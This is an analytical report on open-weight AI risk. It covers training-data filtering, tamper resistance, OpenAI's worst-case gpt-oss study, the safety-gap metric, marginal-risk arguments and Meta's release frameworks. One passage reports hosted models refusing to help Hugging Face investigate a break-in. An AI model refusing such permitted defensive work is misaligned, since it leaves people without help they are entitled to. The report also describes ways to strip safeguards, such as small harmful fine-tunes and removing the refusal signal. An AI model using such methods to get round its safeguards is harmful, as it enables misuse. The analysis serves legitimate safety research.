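The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research group EleutherAI or the UK's AISI. They tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would be harder to tamper with than one that was trained on such text and then made to unlearn it.

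Their filter has two stages. For the first, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A simple program searched every training document for these terms and let through those containing fewer than two. This cleared more than 90% of the documents using almost no compute. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated whether each was really about the dangerous subject or just mentioned pathogens in passing. They trained the classifier on 198,184 examples, some labelled by experts.

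Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost less than $9,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour per chip. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, using 550 billion tokens per model. They trained one on all the data. For the model with the strictest filter, they removed every document that the first stage had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. For another, they used the classifier in the final phase to restore harmless documents. To keep the comparison fair, they repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on the same number of tokens.

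The filtered models did badly on the biology part of WMDP, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. When they then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, the models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times the resistance of the best defences the researchers added after training. They left out TAR because they considered it expensive and delicate, and because it had resisted fine-tuning poorly in earlier tests.

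Three hundred million tokens is about as much text as 3,000 books, and one part in 1,800 of the models' original training data. Attackers therefore need far more material than the 64 examples that defeated refusals in TamperBench, but far less than they would need to train their own model.

Several things could make filtering less effective in practice. The models were small, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one got half of the WMDP biology questions right. Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may learn more from the few relevant documents a filter misses, and so need stricter filtering. They also cite OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, which found that one version of filtering had no useful effect. The details of a filter may matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish enough of them to compare filters.

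It is also unclear whether a model can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless documents, though Anthropic's research on distillation suggests it can. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) states the general objection in its title. A model can lack a piece of knowledge and still learn it quickly. A strong model that already understands ordinary biology and laboratory work probably has less left to learn than the small models in *Deep Ignorance*.

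The claim of "no loss in unrelated abilities" also doesn't cover related ones. The strict filter removed roughly one document in twelve, and Casper and colleagues note that many of these were harmless. A vaccine researcher would probably notice the gaps in the model's knowledge, though a lawyer or a programmer would not.

The most important limit of filtering training data is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a text containing the answer, the model could use it. A guard model could block such a text, but whoever runs the copy can leave the guard out. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts how the model processes dangerous text, whatever the source. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or together, resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the text.

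This matters more now that models often search the web. But a filtered model may be worse at finding the right paper and noticing when a paper is wrong, because experts search better than novices. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this for large models. If it is true, filtering would mainly hold back novices who couldn't find or judge the paper themselves, who are the people developers worry about most in biology. It would have very little effect on a virologist who already has the paper.

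Prompts also give users an easier way around other safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing only against harmful fine-tuning gives an incomplete picture of tamper resistance. Someone running their own copy of a model can instead manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources, often without changing any weights.

### Whether filtering could work for hacking

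Casper and colleagues compare the experiments so far and conclude that filtering works when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has not produced durable safeguards against simpler tendencies, such as writing abusive text, or against very narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it could limit abilities that are closely mixed with useful ones, with hacking as their main example.

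There are good reasons to be pessimistic about filtering training data to keep a model from learning to hack. Much dangerous biology consists of specific findings in a specialist literature, and a model can be excellent at almost everything else without them. Finding a security flaw, however, mostly takes an understanding of what a program does when it receives unexpected input. Programmers need the same understanding to fix ordinary bugs, so a filter that removed it would also make the model bad at programming, one of the main things people pay for.

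A developer could still remove narrower material from the training data, such as collections of ready-made attack code. This might slow down a novice who wants to reuse a known attack, but a model that can read and write code well could probably work out many attacks without it. When GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into attacks, the crucial information was in its input, so filtering the training data would not have removed it.

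TAR lowered a Llama model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 46.4% to 23.6%, and the score stayed low after the attacks. This suggests that the safeguard survived, but a multiple-choice test of facts about security is a poor measure of whether a model can break into a system. A model could answer a question about a technique's name incorrectly and still be able to carry out the technique.

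Filtering might work better at a later stage of training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and a developer that plans to publish its weights could leave out that training. The model would be somewhat less useful to defenders, and models would still gain some hacking ability as their general programming skill improved. Leaving out the training would probably delay the problem by months, which can be valuable if defenders use them.

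### Separable and encrypted weights

Modular training is one of a few ideas for keeping a dangerous ability without publishing it. A developer would steer what a model learns from dangerous documents into a separate part of the weights, then delete that part from the copy it publishes. It could host the complete version for vetted scientists without paying for two training runs. But related knowledge may spread into the rest of the model, especially from documents that nobody labelled as dangerous, so the published part would need the same tests against tampering as any other model.

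Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would give developers back some of the control they lose by publishing weights. A developer could publish encrypted weights and keep the sole ability to encrypt users' requests in the matching form. Users would run the calculations on their own computers but would first have to send every request through the developer's API, so the developer could refuse some. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, which is thousands of times fewer than the 753 billion in GLM-5.3.

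A developer can also lock a model to particular secure hardware, or keep some of its layers on its own servers while users run the rest. Locking requires specialised chips that many users don't have. Splitting a model slows it down because the two parts have to exchange data for every token. Users may also be able to reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Casper and colleagues treat these arrangements as possible steps before full publication. They don't count them as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. A researcher who wants to inspect the weights, or a business that fears a sudden shutdown, would get little from an encrypted model.

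### How much resistance is enough

Outside tests of defences added after training give fairly consistent results. Developers often report that these defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while Casper and colleagues put the best result confirmed by others at several hundred training steps. Some of this gap comes from the difference in units, since 10,000 examples in batches of 32 take just over 300 steps. That difference doesn't explain TAR's original claim of 5,000 steps. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

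The *International AI Safety Report* is more positive about filtering, and its estimate that filtering can be ten times as effective as later defences matches the result in *Deep Ignorance*. These assessments are not independent, because Casper also worked on *Deep Ignorance* and TamperBench, and Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, is an author of the review by Casper and colleagues. However, the review also has authors from both sides of the dispute over TAR, Dan Hendrycks from the original team and Peter Henderson from the team that re-tested it. Their agreement that several hundred steps is the current limit makes that figure more credible.

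Even a tenfold improvement may not be enough. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though the computing costs more for larger models. If the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured grew in proportion to training cost, attackers would have to spend about 1/1,800 of that cost, or some $55,000 for a model that cost $100 million to train. Nobody has shown that resistance grows this way, and attackers may need to spend much less.

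A cost of $55,000 would deter a curious student but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Tamper resistance is also weaker than the safe that Qi and colleagues compare it to, because either of them could upload the modified model for everyone else, while a burglar has to open each safe separately.

The need for data could be a bigger obstacle to attackers than the need for computing power. Restoring biological knowledge takes a large amount of relevant and accurate text, and fewer people can recognise such text than can rent computers. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this would hinder attackers. Much of the literature is public, and attackers may need far less of it for a model that learns faster than the ones O'Brien and colleagues tested.

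## Measuring the risk that remains

Before releasing a model, a developer has to estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards are applied. For a hosted model, it can test the whole service with the filters and refusals switched on, because users will be subject to them too. That test is of little use for an open-weight model, since anyone who wants harmful help can remove the safeguards first.

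### Why tests of the released version mislead

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises estimating an open-weight model's harm from how often it refuses unsafe requests, because a determined attacker will use a modified version of the model. The team, who work at OpenAI, tested the company's open-weight model gpt-oss on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused. After the team trained away the refusals and gave the model more training in biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

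Tse and colleagues describe the result of ordinary testing as a lower bound on the harm a model can do, which may be far greater. They want developers to treat tests under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before open release, and auditors to have full access to the weights.

They add that simulated attacks give a tighter upper bound on harm, which is slightly overstated. A simulated attack also gives a lower bound, though a higher one, because a real attacker might do better than the testers did. It gives an upper bound only if the testers are at least as capable as every attacker they worry about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that developers have to analyse malicious fine-tuning, but says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

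Estimates of the remaining risk depend heavily on the adversary assumed. Zhang makes this point about red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker, and about trials that compare people with and without a model. The results of both vary with who takes part, how long they have and what resources they get. A weekend trial with biology students, for example, provides almost no evidence about what a state laboratory could do. An estimate of worst-case risk therefore needs to describe the adversary, much as a claim of tamper resistance needs to state the attacker's budget.

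### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI studied the larger of its two gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. The researchers assumed the adversary was a skilled team with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This team could do a lot of further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers acted as this adversary, using OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few real attackers could match.

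OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities held up. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and specialist questions, and in cybersecurity, using hacking-competition puzzles. They left out AI self-improvement, a third domain that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

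The study compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to represent what people could already download, and with OpenAI's o3 to represent the hosted frontier. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", a level that in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted version.

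| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
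| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

Even after the extra training, gpt-oss did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio's tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out too late.

The training did little to improve cybersecurity ability. Gains on professional-level puzzles were within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, which require a model to chain many steps together, all the models scored 0% without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

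Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and said this contributed to the decision to release. In the abstract of the conference version, Wallace et al. (2026) instead say the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release was "limited".

OpenAI was assessing a release that it had already prepared, so it had a motive to find the risk small. However, the researchers fine-tuned only their own model, which makes the other open-weight models look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands and overstates the risk that gpt-oss added. Other flaws might hide some risk. The specialist training sets were small, the tools were basic, most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and the team did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered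 out of the original training data.

The cybersecurity finding has become outdated the fastest. The model mostly failed at general skills such as managing its time, using tools correctly and sticking with a promising approach. Developers improve these skills in every generation because ordinary customers want them, so a later model could overcome the failures without any training in hacking. Less than a year later, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on AISI's narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February 2026. OpenAI's study was a reasonable basis for releasing gpt-oss in 2025, but it is weak evidence that the open-weight models of 2026 are safe.

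### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a way to measure how much a model's safeguards are hiding. Their safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. The researchers, at the nonprofit FAR.AI, would ideally measure capability with truly dangerous questions and expert answers, but no such test exists and publishing one could be dangerous in itself. They therefore multiply two things that they can measure:

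effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice test that TAR's developers also used. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model tries to fulfil. The researchers generated these requests with another language model. A model scores close to zero if it either always refuses or knows little or nothing.

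One study removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models with between one billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy on biology rose with size, from around 55% to around 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the modified versions complied with up to 95%. Fine-tuning on only 51 harmful examples was one of the methods that worked.

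At 95% compliance, the smallest model would score about 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 and the largest about 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81. With their safeguards intact, nearly all of the models scored below 0.05, because the larger ones knew more but also refused more reliably. The safety gap therefore grows with model size. A developer that tested only the released versions would conclude that a model with 405 billion weights is about as safe to publish as one with a billion. The Qwen 2.5 models, which go up to 72 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

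The score is a rough proxy. A model with no relevant knowledge that complied with every request would still get 0.25, because guessing among four answers succeeds a quarter of the time, so the score overstates the danger of the smallest models. Models may also do worse on dangerous questions than on the related harmless ones in WMDP, which would make the score too high at every size. Two model families are too few to establish a general rule, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, because a model with more knowledge can reveal more once it stops refusing.

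Removing safeguards sometimes damages a model, but an attacker can avoid most of the damage by choosing the right method. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing the internal signal linked to refusing, which needs no further training, left quality almost unchanged.

In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues likewise found that technical reports on most leading open-weight models include no tests under tampering. In the RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing tests were largely designed for hosted models and fail to account for the risks particular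 to open weights. They recommend "proportional evaluation", a set of approaches suited to open release. They also made the most systematic count, checking 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against these approaches. Only one family met the first four, and most met none.

### What a release exposes and what it adds

In a hypothetical example, a developer's new model solves 70% of a test of hazardous capabilities with its safeguards off and 5% with them on. The best model that anyone can already download solves 65% of the same test with its safeguards removed.

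| Situation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure if the developer hosts the model | Score with safeguards on | 5% |
| Exposure if it publishes the weights | Score with safeguards off | 70% |
| Safety gap | 70 − 5 | 65 points |
| Marginal risk of publishing | 70 − 65 | 5 points |

Publishing the model raises exposure to it from 5% to 70% and adds 5 points to what people can already do. A critic of the release can cite the first figure and a supporter the second, and much of the dispute over open weights comes from people quoting one as if it refuted the other.

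For a decision about one model, the 5-point increase is usually the better guide to how much harm the release will cause. Anyone able to find and run a modified copy of the new model could probably have done the same with the old one and already reached 65%. The 70% is a better guide to the total danger society has to prepare for, regardless of who published the models.

A gain of 5 points on a test can mean more than 5% extra harm. If the success rate on each step rises from 65% with the old model to 70% with the new one, the chance of completing a ten-step project without retries more than doubles, from 1.3% (0.65¹⁰) to 2.8% (0.70¹⁰). Real attackers can retry failed steps, which narrows the difference, but a developer still shouldn't assume that a few points are negligible.

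### The argument against release

The case against publishing a capable model's weights rests on four premises:

1. Safeguards on hosted models stop real misuse.
2. Publishing the weights removes those safeguards.
3. The safeguards that remain inside the weights don't last.
4. The model adds something dangerous that people can't already get.

If all four hold, publishing the model will probably lead to harm that hosting would have prevented. They are not equally secure.

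There is good evidence that hosted safeguards refuse requests, but less evidence that they stop attacks. The Next Web reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers couldn't finish their cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. But Anthropic's misuse cases include groups that got part of what they wanted by persisting or by splitting up their requests. OpenAI seems to have had such people in mind when it used o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker could get from the hosted version. In the example, then, the 5% figure applies to a novice using the hosted model. A skilled attacker gets something between 5% and 70%, but has to spend time and run some risk of a ban.

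Publishing a model's weights clearly removes the developer's filters, logs and bans. It is nearly as clear that defences added after training fail against anyone who tries to break them, since outside testers have broken every such defence they examined closely. These defences are more likely to hold with ordinary users, who often lack the skill or motive to break them.

The fourth premise decides most cases, and whether it is true depends on the model. For gpt-oss it was mostly false in biology, since other open-weight models did about as well on most tests. For GLM-5.3 it looks more plausible, because the model far outscored its predecessor on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. Whatever its general position on open weights, a developer should look for a large jump like this before publishing a model.

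Scores alone can also understate what a release adds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, while the larger gpt-oss model fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If a small new model matched the score of a huge old one, the marginal risk measured by score would be zero, even though many more people could run the new model. A lower price also lets more people use a model. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, though the real computing costs may differ. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also study an open-weight model in private to find weaknesses in similar hosted models, a risk that test scores don't measure.

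### What supporters of release reply

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) made marginal risk central to the debate, meaning the risk open models add beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. The paper reviewed studies of disinformation, biosecurity, cybersecurity, scams and other kinds of misuse, and found that most did not clearly assess this added risk. A study might show that an open model gives dangerous advice without checking whether the same advice is easy to find online.

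They propose a procedure for doing better, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist already.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the weights.
5. Analyse how difficult it would be to defend against this added risk.
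6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

By this standard, OpenAI's gpt-oss study is strong on the threat, the comparison with existing models and the uncertainties. It contains much less about defences, such as whether companies that make DNA to order would notice a dangerous purchase, or how quickly software firms could fix the flaws a model finds.

In January 2025, the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk. Its wording covered decreases in risk as well as increases, so it allows for releases that make people safer.

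Kapoor and Bommasani called the evidence for marginal risk weak, but a lack of good studies doesn't show that the risk is low. They also expected the risk to change as models improved. One of their examples of low marginal risk, using models to find software flaws automatically, already looks dated. In 2024 conventional tools probably did this about as well, but by October 2026 GLM-5.3 was turning published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

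The other main reply, from the July 2026 industry letter, is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This argument is strongest when attackers already have an open-weight model that nobody can take back. Banning the next model would then keep it from small companies and volunteer programmers, while criminals kept using the old one or found a way to get the new one.

The best real example is Hugging Face's response to the July break-in, when hosted models refused to help it investigate. According to Commey, its staff had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence, including material about stolen credentials, away from outside companies.

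The case shows that hosted safeguards can obstruct urgent defensive work and that a local copy can solve the problem. It doesn't show how often this happens, how much longer the investigation would have taken without GLM-5.2, or that the weights have to be public. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready on one's own servers. Commey suggests two ways to give defenders access without open release. A developer could give certain defenders a private copy, or it could run an emergency mode for identified responders, with separate workspaces and a log that nobody can quietly alter. A private copy might leak, as LLaMA's weights did, and an emergency mode wouldn't help a small organisation that hadn't registered before the attack.

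Publishing a strong model also gives it to attackers, who may benefit more than defenders. Commey observes that producing possible attacks often takes less work than checking every fix, and that a fix protects nobody until people install it. Giving more defenders better models will help only if they can use them to get fixes installed faster than attackers can exploit the flaws. The letter's argument depends on defenders being faster, and nobody has yet measured this well.

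### Small increases over many releases

The marginal-risk test has a weakness that Wallace and colleagues themselves point out. Each release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of releases that each look harmless can add up to a dangerous increase in risk. In the illustration, the new model raised the best downloadable score from 65% to 70%. If four more developers each publish a model 5 points better than the last, the score reaches 90%. All five developers can truthfully report that they added only 5 points, though together they added 25. The chance of completing the ten-step project would rise from 1.3% to about 35%.

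Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk too, so that open models don't reach dangerous levels through a series of small increases. A developer could set a ceiling on what it will publish, regardless of what others have released, or measure the increase in risk from a fixed date instead of from the best recent model.

A ceiling binds only the developers who adopt it. If one of the five stops at 80% and the others carry on, it does little more than delay the next step by a few weeks or months, and it loses users to its rivals. If all five stop, the score stays below 80% for as long as the agreement holds. Each developer can therefore argue, with some truth, that somebody else would have released the model anyway, but this defends one company's decision better than it defends the industry's behaviour.

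The Centre for Future Generations warns that without substantial progress on safeguards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". That is too harsh on gpt-oss, since OpenAI tested its worst case before release, but it is fairer to the many models whose developers have published no such test.

### Who withholding delays

Withholding a model can only delay the capability, since other models will eventually catch up. Commey tries to work out when that delay is worthwhile. He considers three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as governments and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and the many defenders spread across companies and volunteer projects. While a developer withholds its model, people look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy, a rival's release or access through an intermediary.

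Each group finds substitutes at its own rate λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. After t years without a release, a member of the group still lacks a substitute with probability e^(−λt). Releasing the model is useful only to those who lack one, so the expected gain to that group at time t is

gain = q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to the group. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have λ = 0.95, an average wait of about 13 months, and defenders have λ = 0.70, about 17 months. If the model is equally useful to both, then one year on the release is worth 39% of its full usefulness to the adversaries and 50% to the defenders. Withholding has therefore hurt the defenders more.

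The same formula also shows the limit of the defenders' argument. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so their λ is near zero and release gives them nearly 100% of its usefulness. Commey stresses that a faster rate for sophisticated adversaries doesn't by itself make release the better choice. How much harm or protection each group produces with the capability matters more than which group gains more of it.

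He then uses a computer model to compare welfare under four policies, counting the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and a one-time penalty for a release that nobody can take back. Welfare is in arbitrary units, and higher is better. He runs the comparison with his baseline assumptions and with 2,048 other combinations.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of the 2,048 combinations where it is best |
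|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Hosted or restricted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Restricted access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. It is the best option in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest quarter. Removable safeguards are worth having because, in the model, they deter many casual attackers, even though they do nothing against skilled ones.

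The policy that does best at the baseline gives defenders a head start of 1.72 years, which is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so he warns against reading the length as a recommendation. The head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of this is

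μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's baseline μ of 2.5, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. The eleven days that Z.ai allowed before publishing GLM-5.3 would succeed about 7% of the time. His rates are guesses, and some defenders can install a fix in a day, but they would have to be wrong by a lot to make eleven days look adequate.

The percentages in the table show how often each policy wins among the assumptions that Commey chose to try, so 43.6% isn't the probability that immediate release is right. Restricted access won in 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. In most combinations he also assumed that release brings larger everyday benefits than restriction does, and restricted access did much better when he shrank that advantage. Someone who thinks that an AI model could help start a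 pandemic can also enter a much larger figure for the harm from a catastrophe than he did, and keeping the model hosted will then come out best.

Commey concludes that none of the policies is best in general, and that a developer should estimate the missing quantities for each release. These include how long each group needs to find a substitute, how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how quickly defenders turn access into protection. Hardly any of these have been measured well yet.

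He also gives a reason not to leave the estimates entirely to developers. A company that hosts its model may restrict too much, because it keeps its subscription income whether or not the restriction protects anybody. Publishing can help a company win users and undercut its competitors while other people suffer the harm from misuse, so companies that publish may do so too much.

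## How Meta's framework treats open release

Commey suspects that companies which publish weights may do so too readily. Meta is a good case to check because it has published weights since 2023 and has twice written down when it would hold a model back. In its first safety framework, from February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model that was too dangerous. Under the April 2026 version, it may deploy such a model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. Whether Meta would openly release the weights of such a model now depends almost entirely on what it accepts as sufficient.

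### Stop, do not release, release

Meta (2025) built its Frontier AI Framework around catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta's staff and outside experts write threat scenarios, which describe how somebody could bring the outcome about. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill learn to carry out complex laboratory work. In another, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish. Meta then assigns each of its most advanced models to one of three risk thresholds:

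- **Critical:** The model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the setting where it plans to deploy the model. Meta stops development and limits access to a few experts.
- **High:** The model gives significant help with a scenario but doesn't enable anyone to carry it out. Meta does not release the model, and only a core research team can use it while Meta tries to reduce the risk.
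- **Moderate:** The model gives no significant help. Meta can release it.

A model uniquely enables a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that model. Few models could meet this test, because if two developers have equally dangerous models, an attacker can use either, and neither uniquely enables the scenario. An outcome also had to be "net new" to count, meaning that nobody could achieve it with existing tools. Both conditions are strict tests of marginal risk, so risk could grow through a series of small increases that meet neither.

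A model could also move from critical to high. Meta would pause development and check whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe if the threat scenario occurred. If it found some, it would add new threat scenarios to the framework and assess the model again, which could lower the rating. This is reasonable in principle, because a model that can complete one step of an attack may not be able to complete the rest. But it let Meta change the test after seeing the result. Meta still could not have released a model whose rating dropped to high.

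Meta set no numerical thresholds because, it argued, the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to define significant help quantitatively. Senior staff would decide by judgement instead.

### What the 2025 mitigations could do for open weights

Meta gave four examples of the mitigations it uses:

- fine-tuning;
- misuse filtering, together with procedures for responding to misuse;
- sanctions screening and "geogating", which deny access to people on sanctions lists or in certain countries;
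- staged release, to give the outside world time to prepare.

Of the mitigations Meta's framework lists, only fine-tuning stays with the model once its weights are published, and further fine-tuning can undo it. Misuse filtering runs on Meta's servers, so it does not cover copies run elsewhere. Screening applies to the first download but not to copies passed on afterward. Staged release ends when the weights come out, although any flaws that defenders fixed during the stage stay fixed.

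Meta presented these safeguards as examples and said its choice would depend on how it planned to release a model. It did not give a separate list for open release, even though it wrote in the same document that it intended to keep releasing models openly. It named better monitoring of open models after release as a subject for future research, which suggests that it did not yet have a good method.

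The instruction not to release high-risk models partly made up for this gap. But Meta also planned to reduce the risk of such models to moderate, and could then release them. Whether it could release them openly depended on whether it counted refusal training as reducing the risk of a model that other people could retrain. Meta promised to account for tools that an attacker might add to a model, but did not explicitly promise to test what happens when an attacker trains the model further.

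### What changed in April 2026

Meta published the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026, a day before it launched its new model, Muse Spark. This version adds a third area of risk, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system. It also has new rules for the three thresholds.

| Risk threshold | What puts a model there | What Meta does |
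|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting | "Develop with mitigations": continues only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | "Deploy with mitigations": deploys only with safeguards that it has shown to reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
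| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to a scenario | "Deploy" |

Meta assigns the threshold before it applies safeguards, so a model can be high and still go on sale.

To contribute substantially, a model only has to be a material factor in the outcome, which makes it easier for a model to count as dangerous. If five companies had models that would each give a terrorist group the same useful advice, none would uniquely enable an attack, but all five could substantially contribute to one. In its change log, Meta describes the new phrase as replacing "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both the high and the critical level. That slightly overstates the change, because in 2025 a model needed only to give significant help to count as high, and because "uniquely enable" remains in one half of the critical definition.

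Meta loosened its prescribed responses to risk levels. According to the change log, "Stop" became "Develop with mitigations", "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta may now proceed at every level if it has validated enough safeguards. The practical difference may be small, since Meta could already lower a model's level in 2025. But under the old wording, an employee who opposed a release could point to a plain instruction. Now they would have to argue about whether the safeguards are good enough, which is the hardest question to settle for open weights.

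Another change, which doesn't appear in the log, works in the other direction. An outcome is now "net new" if nobody could achieve it with existing tools *without general-purpose AI*. Under the old wording, an attack was no longer new once an open-weight model had made it easy, so it could fall outside the framework. Under the new wording it stays inside, which partly answers the worry about a series of small increases. But Meta hasn't applied the idea consistently. It still defines an uplift study, an experiment that compares people with and without a model, as one in which the comparison group may use existing AI models. A new model could therefore show little uplift just because other developers had already published something similar.

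### What Meta promises to do before an open release

Meta's commitments on open weights are much more specific than they were in 2025. When Meta tests safeguards on a hosted model, it assumes an attacker with API access and the best available prompting techniques. For open weights, and for hosted models with a fine-tuning API, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour by training it further.

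Before publishing weights, Meta also promises "domain-specific capability training", which means training the model further in a dangerous subject to measure the capability an attacker could give it. Meta may also remove the model's refusals for these tests. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss. The commitment is an improvement for Meta, which, as far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell in mid-2025, had never published tests of its models without their safeguards.

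In its cybersecurity tests, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and hardly any defences, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower and stops there. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and will not deploy the model as planned until it has run harder tests. Meta confirms the high rating if, for example, the model gets through a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm, or can exploit a critical flaw in popular software. For an open release, Meta repeats the tests on a fine-tuned version.

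Ten attempts are a sensible allowance for a hosted model but too few for a downloaded copy. If a model solves each puzzle 70% of the time within ten attempts, it would solve it 97% of the time within thirty (1 − 0.3³), assuming that the attempts are independent and the puzzles equally hard. Meta would rate this model as moderate or lower in both cases. This does limited damage because solving simple puzzles is a long way from attacking a company, but allowing more attempts for open weights would take Meta only some extra computing time.

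Meta will also update its published risk report, which it calls a preparedness report, when it opens the weights of a model that it previously hosted. It promises to do this "promptly" but does not promise to do it before the release. The order hardly matters for a hosted model, because Meta can still act on a critic's objection a week after launch. Once the weights are public, a critic who finds a mistake in the report is too late to affect the release.

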